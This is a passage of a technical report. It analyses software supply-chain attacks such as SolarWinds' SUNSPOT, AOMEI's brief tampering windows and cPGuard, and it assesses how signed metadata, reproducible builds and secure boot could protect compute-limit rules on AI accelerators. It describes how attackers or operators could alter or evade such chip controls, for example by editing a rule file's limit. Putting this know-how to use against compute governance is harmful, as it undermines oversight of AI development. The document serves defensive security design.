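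Delaying an update protected some M.E.Doc customers, but operators of AI chips might not have that option. A firm that had installed one of the clean updates after 15 May, but not yet the one of 22 June, had no backdoor on 27 June. NotPetya could still reach it from another network, but not through M.E.Doc. If accelerators stop working unless they receive regular renewals, their operators can't wait a few days to see whether an update is safe. The signers could test each rule on a few chips first, as Uptane's guide recommends for vehicles. This would catch honest mistakes, but a thief with enough keys would skip the test.

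The registration numbers that the backdoor collected would also have let the attackers choose their victims. Uptane's Director similarly keeps a record of every device. An intruder in such a service for AI chips could look up which accelerators belong to a particular company or country and attack only those. Keeping the list of owners on a separate system and giving the update server only serial numbers would make this harder.

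## ASUS, Notepad++, AOMEI and cPGuard: brief or selective tampering with updates

NotPetya spread so widely that its victims noticed it within hours. At ASUS, Notepad++ and AOMEI, attackers limited who received their malware or how long they offered it, and went unnoticed for weeks or months. At cPGuard, a fake update reached nearly 3,000 servers before the vendor stopped it.

### ASUS: malware with a valid signature

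The computer maker ASUS supplies a program called Live Update, which fetches updates for its customers' machines. In 2019 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had used it to distribute a backdoor. According to Security Affairs, they had taken a genuine program from 2015 and added code that fetched and installed the backdoor. Kaspersky found that the altered program still had a valid signature, so the attackers must have had the signing key or some way to get the file signed. A client that checked only for the vendor's signature would have accepted it.

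The malicious code acted only on machines that were on a list, so someone who tested the update would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Whether TUF would have helped ASUS depends on how the attackers got the signature. If they could sign programs and upload them to the update server, but had no access to offline targets keys, customers' computers would have rejected the malicious program because no signed targets file listed its hash. A threshold requiring signatures from more than one of those keys would have protected ASUS if one were stolen. If the attackers altered the program before staff approved the release, TUF would not have stopped them.

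A rule update for AI chips could single out a few machines in the same way. It might identify them by hashes of their serial numbers, which would hide the targets from anyone reading the rule. Approvers could refuse to sign a rule unless they can tell which chips it affects.

### Notepad++: false instructions for selected users

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows. Its updater asks the project's website for a *manifest*, a small file that describes the latest version and gives its location. In June 2025 attackers broke into the shared hosting server that ran the website. Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates* reports that they had access to the server until 2 September and later used stolen internal credentials to keep redirecting update traffic. TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers* dates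 the end of the breach to December.

The attackers redirected only certain users, whose updaters then received a malicious manifest. Anomali, a security company, says fewer than two dozen machines were affected worldwide. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, cites an attribution of the attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese hacking group.

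The first public signs came from victims in early December 2025, when the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of three organisations where attackers had got in through Notepad++. By then the attack had been going on for about six months. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reported that the victims Beaumont had spoken to had interests in East Asia.

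Notepad++ maintainer Don Ho said the attackers had broken in at the hosting company and had not used flaws in the program's own code, according to The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026). The break-in let them redirect the traffic, but the false manifests led to infections only because the updater did too little to verify what it received.

To fix this, the developers made Notepad++ 8.8.9 check the certificate and signature of each downloaded installer. They planned for version 8.9.2 to also require a valid signature on the XML file, which appears to be the manifest.

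Checking only the installer would stop attackers from substituting their own program, but they could still use a false manifest for a rollback or freeze attack. A signed manifest with a version number and an expiry date would let the updater detect both.

Signed metadata therefore mattered most here. One signing key would have been enough, as long as the developers kept it away from the hosting company. A threshold requiring signatures from several keys would have added little, since the attackers are not known to have reached the developers' computers. Consistent snapshots would not have mattered much either, because each update is a single installer.

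### AOMEI: a few minutes at a time

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered configuration files on the company's servers and restored the genuine files after five to ten minutes. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes this as the first attack of this kind its investigators had seen with such brief periods of tampering.

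The attackers did not need to change AOMEI's program or find a flaw in it. They used the part that fetches promotional messages. Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, reconstructed the steps for the security company ManageEngine:

1. The backup program downloads a configuration file that contains the web address of an archive of promotional material and the archive's hash.
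2. It downloads the archive, compares it with that hash and unpacks it into a folder for web pages. The attackers' archive also contained a malicious program.
3. A second AOMEI program downloads another configuration file from a different server and follows its instructions. In the attack, it opened a page from the archive in a window measuring one pixel by one pixel.
4. The page started the malicious program, which installed a backdoor and then deleted itself.

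AOMEI's software did check the archive's hash, but the attackers controlled the file that contained the hash and could replace that too. The software used MD5, an outdated hash function, but a stronger one would not have helped. The encrypted connection didn't help either, because it led to AOMEI's real servers, where the attackers had changed the files.

On 28 May, ManageEngine's monitoring software recorded the backup program installing a remote-administration tool at two unrelated organisations in different countries. One of them asked ManageEngine about it on 7 June. The malicious program had already deleted itself, and VirusTotal, a service that collects and scans suspicious files, had no record of its hash, so the researchers worked from their software's record of which programs had started which others. They later found a matching sample by searching for the product name it used.

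ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that AOMEI first blamed someone altering its updates in transit. The attackers struck at least twice more after the warning. In October, AOMEI confirmed that the attackers had altered files on its servers, but it had not yet identified or notified the infected customers. Netzwoche's *Angreifer verbreiten Malware über AOMEI-Updates* (2026) reports that organisations in Switzerland were among those infected.

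If AOMEI had signed both configuration files with an offline key and its software had checked the signatures, the attack would have failed, whether the attackers changed the files on the server or in transit. A signed snapshot would have helped only against a mix-and-match attack, such as one that paired a genuine archive with genuine instructions from another date.

### cPGuard: nearly 3,000 servers in about 70 minutes

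cPGuard is a security program for Linux web-hosting servers. It installs its own updates and runs as *root*, the account with full control of a machine. In November 2026 an attacker used its update channel to steal passwords and keys from customers' servers. Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, gives this timeline, based on notices from the program's maker, OPSSHIELD:

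| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 November, 15:38 | The attacker starts probing OPSSHIELD's billing website |
| 16:34 | The attacker registers as a customer under a false name and orders a free trial |
| 21:17 | The attacker installs the trial to study how it communicates with OPSSHIELD |
| 22:58 | The attacker can run commands on the billing and licensing server |
| 2 November, 02:04 to 02:09 | The attacker uploads the fake update with a stolen access key |
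| 02:08 to 03:20 | About 2,950 customers' servers install it |
| 02:13 | The attacker copies three of OPSSHIELD's cloud servers |

Two days later, Zorz (2026) reported in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* that OPSSHIELD had not yet worked out how the attacker got the access key. The company linked the speed of the attack to AI tools, which let attackers read unfamiliar code and write their own tools in hours.

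The attack may have lasted longer than the roughly 70 minutes the timeline indicates. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) shows sample log entries in which a server installs five of the fake versions between 02:46 and 12:46 on 2 November. A different time zone could shift these times but not explain the ten-hour gap. The entries may only be illustrations, but if they came from a real server, the channel delivered malware for much longer than 70 minutes. OPSSHIELD says only that it detected the attack within 12 hours.

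The fake update collected password hashes, keys and command histories, and left a hidden way to regain root access. It sent the stolen data to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker picked it up. Alum (2026) points out in *cPGuard Update Hijack* that a firewall set to trust the vendor's servers would not have flagged this traffic. The backdoor in M.E.Doc had also communicated through its vendor's server.

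An *access key* for storage lets its holder upload files but not sign them. If cPGuard had required signatures from an offline key, customers' servers would have rejected the attacker's fake update. The published accounts describe only a stolen access key, which suggests that the program did not check signatures or that OPSSHIELD's systems signed new uploads automatically. TUF would have helped in the second case only if people had to approve each release with offline keys.

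A signature threshold would have mattered if the attacker had found a signing key on one of the three copied servers. Consistent snapshots would not have stopped the attack, because the fake update didn't depend on mixing genuine files. Waiting a day before installing each update would have protected most customers, provided OPSSHIELD withdrew the fake versions soon after detecting them. But it would also leave servers exposed for a day longer when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

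### Why configuration needs a signature too

At AOMEI, the program customers had installed was genuine and signed by its maker, but it fetched and ran malware because it followed instructions in an unsigned file. A signature on a program shows that the code has not changed, but the code's behaviour can still depend on data it reads later.

Requiring a signature on every program would only partly close this gap. It would have blocked the unsigned program that installed AOMEI's backdoor. But the attackers also used a genuine, signed remote-administration program, which they made load their code from a file in the same folder. In other cases an attacker might need no new code, because a changed setting can make a genuine program switch off a security feature or contact a different server.

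Anything a device downloads can serve as an update channel if the device acts on it, even promotional messages, though few people would think of them that way. Makers may leave configuration unsigned because they want to change it quickly and often, and fetching an offline key for every new advertisement would seem excessive.

A rule for an AI accelerator would normally be configuration. Suppose a chip's firmware contains general code for limiting training compute and reads the limit from a separate file. An attacker who changes 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ in that file raises the limit tenfold without changing the firmware, so the firmware's hash stays the same and its signature remains valid. The chip might be able to send an *attestation*, a signed statement about what it is running, but if that statement covers only the firmware, an inspector would not see the change.

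The chip should therefore check signatures on the rules themselves, and its attestation should include their hash and version number. It should apply the same checks to any other settings that could weaken a rule, such as the list of approvers, the time source and the update address. The firmware also needs a safe response to a missing rule file. If it treats a missing limit as no limit, an operator could avoid the limit by deleting the file.

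### Why short or selective attacks escape ordinary checks

A security company can test an update server by downloading its files from time to time and scanning them. If it does this once a day at a random time, its chance of catching a particular ten-minute window in which the server delivers malicious files is 10 in 1,440, or about 0.7%. If the attackers open ten such windows on different days, the chance of catching at least one is about 7%. Anyone who investigates after the windows close will find genuine files on the server.

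Short windows also limit how many victims an attacker reaches, unless devices check for updates often. If ten thousand AI chips each checked for new rules once an hour, at evenly spread times, a ten-minute window would reach about 1,700 of them. An attacker who knew when one data centre's chips checked could time the attack to match. The effect might last much longer than the window, because a chip that accepted a false rule would keep it until the next valid update.

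Checking the server every five minutes would catch a ten-minute window of tampering, unless the attacker gives the checker a genuine file. The Notepad++ attackers did not need short windows because they redirected only the users they targeted. Other users, including most researchers who tested the updater, would have received the normal response. With so few infected machines, antivirus companies also had little chance of collecting a sample.

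In the ASUS attack, the malicious program checked whether each computer it ran on was a target, so obtaining and running the file was not enough to detect the attack. Someone had to study the code, even though its valid signature made it look trustworthy.

Attacks with few victims may be more typical than attacks like NotPetya. According to Google Cloud, Google's threat researchers found that compromises of vendors' source code or update channels remained rare in 2025 and early 2026. Most of the handful they knew of were espionage with deliberately limited targets. There may have been others, since an attack on 20 computers is much less likely to be discovered than one on 3,000.

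### What stored metadata would show

A TUF client needs only its latest trusted metadata for most checks. If it also kept the older files, with the time it received each one, investigators could find out later what it had been offered. This would take little space. A chip that received a one-kilobyte timestamp file every day would collect less than 2 MB in five years.

If the attackers have no signing keys, the useful evidence is the file that the client rejected. A version of Notepad++ that checked signed manifests could have saved the first false manifest in June 2025, months before victims traced their break-ins to the program. If someone had read the error report, the saved file would have shown that somebody had tampered with the update. It would not have identified the attacker, because anyone can make a file with an invalid signature.

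Validly signed files are stronger evidence. Suppose two data centres compare their records and find two different targets files, both numbered 41 and both with enough valid signatures. One allows 10²⁶ FLOP and the other 10²⁷. An operator could not have forged either file, so either the keyholders signed both or someone else used their keys. Either data centre could prove this to an outsider with only the two files and the public keys.

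Once someone had discovered the malicious file in an attack like the one on ASUS, every owner could search their stored metadata for its hash and learn whether and when they had received it. The metadata would not reveal the list of targets, because all customers could have the same metadata. Such records might also have helped identify AOMEI's infected customers.

Version numbers alone are less useful. In OPSSHIELD's examples, cPGuard's installation log lists the version a server installed but no hash. Duggan found that OPSSHIELD had published hashes for four variants of the malicious script, which the attacker distributed under eight version numbers. An owner who finds version 5.88.15 in the log knows the server is at risk, but can't tell from that entry which variant it received.

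The device must also store its records where an update cannot change them. The malicious cPGuard script ran as root, so it could have edited or deleted the log. OPSSHIELD warns that a server with no suspicious log entries may still have run the script. In the AOMEI attack, the malware deleted itself, but ManageEngine could still reconstruct the attack because separate software had recorded the events. An AI chip could similarly send signed copies of its records to another system.

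Such records are less useful when the operator benefits from the tampering. An operator who secretly received a looser limit could hide the signed file or block the chip's reports. Other operators would have only the normal file and nothing to compare it with, so some designs require signers to publish every approved file in a public log.

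## SolarWinds: malicious code signed by the vendor itself

At Notepad++, AOMEI and cPGuard, attackers tampered with files on their way to customers, and a signature made with an offline key would have exposed the change. At SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software, attackers added a backdoor while the company's own server was building the product. SolarWinds then signed the result and released it as usual.

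### A swap on the build server

The product was Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that administrators often give Orion wide privileges, which made it a valuable target.

Developers write a program like Orion as source code and keep it in a shared repository. A *build server* takes the source code and runs a compiler, which turns it into the files that customers install. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers did not modify the repository. They put a program on the build server instead, which investigators named SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, by a security company that helped with the investigation, describes how it worked:

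1. SUNSPOT checked once a second whether Microsoft's build program, MsBuild, was running.
2. When it found MsBuild, it read the program's memory to see whether it was building Orion.
3. If so, SUNSPOT saved a copy of one source file and replaced the original with a version that contained the backdoor.
4. The compiler read the altered file and built the backdoor into Orion.
5. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT put the original file back.

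A developer who looked at the source code before or after a build would have found nothing wrong. The attackers also tried to avoid build errors, which the staff would have investigated. Before replacing the source file, SUNSPOT checked that the file's hash matched the expected value, probably because the altered version might not have compiled alongside newer code. The attackers also switched off compiler warnings for the lines they had added.

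SolarWinds signed Orion's files after compiling them, so the attackers did not need a signing key. CISA confirms that the malicious file carried a signature from SolarWinds' legitimate certificate.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The attackers get into SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into an Orion release |
| 20 February 2020 | They begin inserting the backdoor |
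| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases versions that contain it |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove their code from the build environment |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

These dates come from SolarWinds. Its first account, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, had dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. The company never established how the attackers got in.

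### 18,000 downloads and fewer than 100 victims

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes what the backdoor, called SUNBURST, did on a customer's server. It stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days, then looked up an internet address containing the customer's network name in encoded form, so the attackers could see whose server they had reached. Depending on their answer, the backdoor shut itself down permanently or contacted another server for commands. Its network traffic imitated Orion's.

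By SolarWinds' count, up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access. From a sample of the address look-ups, the company estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, but US agencies also reported, in a joint statement published by CISA (2021), that follow-on attacks hit far fewer than 18,000 customers. By 5 January 2021 they had identified fewer than ten US government agencies among the victims.

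Two customers had reported suspicious activity before December 2020. SolarWinds investigated the first case with the customer and two outside security companies, but by its account none of them found the backdoor. According to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, FireEye, another security company, discovered it while investigating a break-in at FireEye itself. FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after SolarWinds signed one of the malicious files. In April 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

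### Why TUF and Uptane would have accepted the update

TUF assumes that the vendor's internal processes are secure. If SolarWinds had used it, the targets keyholders would have approved the backdoored Orion update in good faith, and customers' computers would have accepted it because its hash matched the one in the signed metadata.

Uptane's second repository would not have helped either, because carmakers usually add the same deliveries to both. If SUNSPOT had been on a brake supplier's build server, even a video call to confirm the hash would not have exposed the tampering, since the supplier's staff would have read out the hash of the malicious file. A few days of testing on vehicles would have revealed nothing if the backdoor stayed inactive for as long as SUNBURST did. ENISA uses SolarWinds as its example of how, if nobody detects tampering during the build, the later steps proceed as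 normal and devices install the update.

Requiring multiple signatures on each release, for example from three of five people, doesn't prevent this attack if all five receive the same file from the same build server, because they will all sign the backdoor. The requirement makes it harder to steal enough keys, but the SolarWinds attackers didn't steal any. If the server had a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, the risk from this attack would be 2% whether one person signed or five.

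More signers help only if they check the file in a way that doesn't depend on that server. At SolarWinds, the most practical check would have been for each signer to rebuild Orion from the source code on a separate machine and compare the results. Reading the source code in the repository would have missed the malicious code, which wasn't there. Running the program on a test computer would probably have missed it too, since SUNBURST waited almost two weeks before acting and stopped if it found certain security tools. An expert could have decompiled the finished file and looked for unfamiliar code, but Orion was a large product and the attackers had chosen names that matched the style of the existing code.

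### A signed record of each step

*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for checking how a vendor made a file. The project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each step and the files that should pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. The customer's computer then compares these records with the layout. If someone replaces a program after one server compiles it but before another packages it, the hashes in the two records differ and the customer's computer rejects the program.

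SUNSPOT's change was harder to detect because it happened within a single step. SUNSPOT replaced the source file only once MsBuild was running, so a build server that hashed its source files just before starting MsBuild would have recorded the hash of the genuine file. The server would then have recorded the hash of the malicious program as its output, and these records would have satisfied the layout. An intruder with full control of the server could also have signed false records. Torres-Arias and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls a step can tamper with its output. For important steps, they recommend a threshold, which requires several parties to carry out the same step and report the same result.

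Before the SolarWinds attack, in-toto's designers examined 30 other attacks and estimated that the in-toto set-ups they had studied could have dealt with 83% to 100% of them. In-toto would probably not have stopped SUNSPOT if only one server had built the software.

One of those set-ups, at the monitoring company Datadog, avoids the problem for some software. Datadog distributes these programs in Python, which customers' computers can run without a compiler, so each package contains the source files as the developers wrote them. The customer's computer compares those files with the versions a developer signed with a hardware key, so an intruder on the build server can't add code without causing a mismatch. Orion's customers could not have made this comparison because they received compiled files.

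### Builders whose results must match

Two builders can compare compiled programs only if the build is *reproducible*. *in-toto at the Reproducible Builds Summit-Paris 2018* (Pühringer, 2019) gives the usual definition, which is that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. Courtès (2022) mentions builds that include the current time or a random number in the finished file, or whose output depends on the computer's hardware.

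In-toto's designers helped Debian, a version of Linux, use independent builders. Various institutions rebuild Debian's packages and sign their results, and a user's computer can require matching results from *k* of the *n* institutions before it installs a package. After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments with different login credentials and comparing the outputs. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three. But SolarWinds runs all of them itself, so customers have to trust its claim that the outputs matched.

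To see how two builders would catch an attack, suppose a chip maker and an outside laboratory each build the maker's firmware version 13 from the same signed source code. The firmware builds reproducibly, but an intruder has put a program like SUNSPOT on the maker's server.

| | Maker's server | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hash of the source code | 5d20… | 5d20… |
| What the compiler actually read | Source code with a backdoor | Genuine source code |
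| Hash of the finished firmware | b81f… | 3ac7… |

The maker and the laboratory each hold one TUF targets key, and the chips require both signatures. Each party builds the firmware itself and signs a targets file only if the file lists the hash of its own build. The maker signs a file listing b81f…, but the laboratory's build has the hash 3ac7…, so the laboratory refuses to sign that file. The laboratory's own file, which lists 3ac7…, lacks the maker's signature. The chips reject both files and keep running version 12. The threshold works here because the two signers have checked the firmware independently. The chips need no software beyond TUF.

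The mismatch doesn't show which builder was compromised, or whether either was. If a third builder also gets 3ac7…, the maker's server is probably the source of the mismatch. Requiring two matching results out of three would also let the maker release the genuine version without waiting for the investigation.

The builders must also be independent of each other. If each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and the two events are unrelated, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. If both use the same compiler, and there is a 0.5% chance that someone has tampered with it, that chance rises to about 0.54%, more than 13 times as high. A malicious compiler can insert a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program, as Ken Thompson described in his Turing Award lecture. Both builders would then produce the same malicious firmware, so their hashes would match. Courtès describes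 how developers of the Guix software collection reduced this risk. They used to build from about 250 MiB of compiled programs that nobody could inspect, but by 2022 they could build everything from a single program of a few hundred bytes.

An independent builder needs the source code, which chip makers may want to keep secret. A government that has to approve new firmware might therefore have to rely on a laboratory that both it and the maker trust. Matching builds also can't reveal a change to the source code itself, as Thandy's *Glider* draft noted.

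### CrowdStrike: a genuine update that crashed computers

An update can also do great harm without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which had analysed SUNSPOT, sent customers a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. It receives frequent data files with patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of pattern, introduced that February, was defined with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The file of 19 July had a real condition there, so the software tried to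 read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed.

Several checks had missed the error. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that examined the new file before release, also assumed the software would supply 21 values. The company had also released several earlier files of this type without trouble.

CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. In a *staged rollout*, the maker sends an update to a small group of machines, waits, and checks their reports before sending it to a larger group. If something goes wrong, the maker stops the rollout and returns the affected machines to the old version. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts for its data files and gave customers more control over when and where they receive those files.

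For ten thousand AI chips, the groups might be 10 chips, then 100, then 1,000, then the rest, with a day between them. A file that crashed every chip immediately would disable only the first 10, but the last group gets every update three days late. Staged rollout catches only faults that appear during the wait, so it would have done little against SUNBURST.

Many faults in a rule update might not appear in time either. A cap on training compute does nothing until a training run reaches it, which could take months. The test chips would need a cap low enough to reach within hours. CrowdStrike made a similar change to its tests, which now use a real condition in every field. During the rollout, an inspector would also have to distinguish chips still waiting for the new rule from chips whose operator was blocking it.

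### Is a short rule easier to check?

A rule for AI chips might be much shorter than a program. One page could state which chips it covers, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a three-month wait for large imports of data and an expiry date. If several states had to sign the rule, each could have its own staff check the page against what the states had agreed, without needing the chip maker's source code. The chips would receive the same text that the signers had read, so there would be no compiler or build server for an attacker to exploit. Datadog's customers get a similar benefit when their computers compare Python files with the developers' originals.

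But the signers would have to read the rule on separate systems. If they all used one program to display and sign it, an intruder who compromised that program, as the SolarWinds attackers compromised the build server, could show them 10²⁶ while they signed a file containing 10²⁷.

Some short files are also hard to understand, such as a rule that identifies its target chips only by hashed serial numbers. A rule could include a small machine-learning model that decides whether a job counts as training, and nobody could predict the model's decisions by reading its weights. If the rule format allowed loops or references to other files, checking a rule could become as difficult as checking a program.

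Even a rule that looks simple depends on the firmware that interprets it. Someone reading CrowdStrike's file would have seen an ordinary condition in the 21st field, and could have spotted the error only by knowing that the software supplied 20 values. Ten signers relying on the same incorrect description of the format would all have approved the file, as the Content Validator did. Signers should therefore test each rule on real chips with the current firmware, using both jobs it should block and jobs it should allow.

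The firmware is a large compiled program, so signers can't check it by reading it, as they could with a short rule file. An attacker who added a backdoor during the build could make chips ignore the limit even if every rule file were genuine. The maker would therefore still need independent builders for the firmware.

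## How server chips and AI accelerators verify firmware today

Careful builds and multiple signatures protect an AI chip only if the chip refuses to run firmware that lacks them. Many data-centre chips already check their firmware each time they start, a process called *secure boot*. Some can also reject old versions and prove to an outsider what firmware they are running. Their makers designed these checks mostly to stop intruders, so the checks are less effective against an owner who wants to keep the old firmware.

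### From the fuses to the firmware

Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that verifies the rest of the chip. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. The CHIPS Alliance specification, *Caliptra*, covers processors, GPUs, network cards and storage drives. Its publishers intend chip makers to use the reference code unmodified.

Suppose the chip maker from the earlier examples sells an accelerator that contains Caliptra, and the owner has installed firmware version 13. When the chip starts, it goes through these steps:

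1. It runs a small program from *read-only memory* (ROM). The maker fixed this program during manufacture, and every later check depends on it.
2. The ROM program takes the maker's public keys, which arrive with the firmware, and compares their hash with one stored in the chip's *fuses*. A fuse is a tiny component that changes permanently from 0 to 1 when the chip burns it.
3. It checks other fuses to see whether the maker has revoked the key that signed this firmware.
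4. It verifies the maker's signature and, if the owner has registered a key, the owner's signature too.
5. It compares the firmware's *security version number* with an *anti-rollback counter* in the fuses and rejects a lower number.
6. It records a hash of the firmware, called a *measurement*, and starts the firmware.

The security version number is separate from the ordinary version number. For example, versions 10 to 12 might all have security version 4, so the owner can move freely between them. Version 13 fixes a serious flaw and has security version 5. Once the chip has burned the fuse for security version 5, it will never run version 12 again, so if version 13 turns out to be faulty, the maker has to sign a version 14.

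CHIPS Alliance gives the anti-rollback counter 128 bits of fuses and stores it as a bitmap, so it can rise at most 128 times. That is plenty for occasional firmware flaws, but a maker who raised it with each weekly rule renewal would use it up in about two and a half years. Another fuse switches off the anti-rollback check, so an inspector would need to know whether the maker had burned that fuse.

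The counter doesn't force anyone to install an update. If the owner never installs version 13, the counter stays at 4 and version 12 keeps starting normally, with valid signatures.

In step 4, the maker's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's ensures that only updates the owner has authorised reach the device. Requiring an owner's signature could have let cPGuard's customers hold back the fake update. But on an AI accelerator, it would also let the operator veto any rule delivered in the firmware.

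### How a chip proves what it is running

Caliptra uses a standard method called DICE to tie a chip's keys to its firmware. Each chip has a random secret that software cannot read. Before starting a program, the chip computes

next secret = *f*(current secret, hash of the next program),

where *f* is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The program receives only the new secret, from which the chip derives a signing key. Changing one character of the program changes the hash, the secret and the key. Altered firmware therefore cannot sign as if it were the genuine version.

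An outsider can use this key to check the chip through *attestation*. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with its measurements. The outsider then verifies the signature, checks a certificate that links the key to the chip's maker, and compares the measurements with expected values. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old signed response.

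Caliptra measures configuration as well as code, because settings such as debugging modes can let an operator read a customer's unencrypted data. A chip could measure a file of rules in the same way.

Attacks by someone with physical access are harder to prevent. An attacker can sometimes make a chip skip a check by briefly disturbing its voltage or clock. The specification strongly recommends countermeasures against this, but it does not cover attacks that open the chip's package. It also acknowledges that someone with physical access can "trivially nullify" update and recovery functions, wherever the designer puts them. An operator keeps the chips in its own building for years, so the guarantee processor's designers want to seal both the processor and the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure.

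### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Most devices use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private key for either from the public key. This matters for chips that stay in use for many years and have key hashes in permanent fuses, because anyone who broke the maker's key could sign firmware for every chip that still trusted it.

Caliptra offers two alternatives, LMS signatures from version 1.0 (February 2024) and ML-DSA from version 2.0 (April 2025) (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). LMS is a conservative choice because it relies only on the strength of a hash function. However, an LMS key consists of a fixed number of one-time keys, and using one of them twice may enable forgeries. Staff must therefore keep an exact record of which ones they have used, even after restoring a backup. ML-DSA has no such restriction but depends on newer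 mathematics.

A maker can require a quantum-resistant signature in addition to an elliptic-curve one, so a forger has to break both. Thales, which sells signing hardware, describes this option for Caliptra 1.x and recommends creating the quantum-resistant (LMS) keys on several secure devices in different places. Microsoft says Caliptra 2.1 adds protection against attackers who try to extract secrets by measuring, for example, a chip's power use.

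Requiring signatures from two algorithms does not add a second approver if the maker holds both keys. A corrupt employee could still obtain both signatures, or a court could order the maker to produce them.

### What Nvidia's GPUs check

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had similar protections for several generations. By the Ampere generation, Nvidia had added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke firmware, and countermeasures against induced faults. The next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, added a root of trust on the GPU itself and attestation of the start-up process.

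The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the first check. The computer's driver sends the location of the first piece of firmware to a small security processor on the GPU, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The security processor starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. Because the public key arrives with the firmware, the GPU must already contain something to check the key against, presumably a hash, as in Caliptra. A large quantum computer would break RSA.

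In an Nvidia GPU's *confidential computing* mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server, only firmware signed by Nvidia can run. The GPU's owner does not appear to have a second signature like the one in Caliptra.

Nvidia also controls most of what a verifier relies on. In its switch systems, Nvidia gives each attesting component an identity key that only that component can use, with a certificate from Nvidia's own authority. For GPUs, Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists fields including the verifier's random number, the hardware model, whether secure boot is on, and whether the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware match Nvidia's reference files.

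A successful attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware. It would not expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds. If an intruder added a backdoor while Nvidia was building the firmware, Nvidia would sign the result and probably publish a matching reference file, so every infected GPU would pass.

It is less clear whether owners can go back to old firmware. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a restriction for HGX Hopper boards, which combine several GPUs. If they use confidential computing with firmware 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware refuses the older versions, or only that Nvidia won't help customers who install them. The wording also suggests that owners can reverse some other updates. They may have good reason to, since version 1.6.0 had a fault that could make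 a GPU disappear from the server's internal connection during start-up.

### A faulty check in AMD's processors

In February 2025, AMD announced fixes for a flaw in how its processors verify *microcode*, the low-level instructions that control how a processor runs programs. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) credits five Google researchers with finding the flaw and lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD initially listed only Zen 1 to Zen 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*.

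The flaw was in how AMD hashed files, not in its signing keys. Signing a file's hash protects the file only if nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash. A post on the Openwall (2025) mailing list quotes the researchers' explanation that AMD had used CMAC instead of a proper hash function. CMAC is a *message authentication code*, which lets people who share a secret key detect changes to their messages, but it does not offer the same protection against someone who knows the key. AMD's genuine signature on one file could therefore also be valid for a different file.

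An attacker needs administrator rights on the computer to load malicious microcode. That limits the added danger on an ordinary PC, because an attacker with those rights can already do a lot of harm. The vulnerability matters more for AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which is meant to protect a cloud customer's data even from the server's administrator. SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections* reported that malicious microcode could defeat SEV. The operator of an AI accelerator would normally have administrator rights too.

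The flaw also affects GPUs indirectly. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's confidential computing needs a processor with a matching feature, such as AMD's SEV. A server could therefore fail to protect a customer's data even if its GPU had verified all its own firmware correctly.

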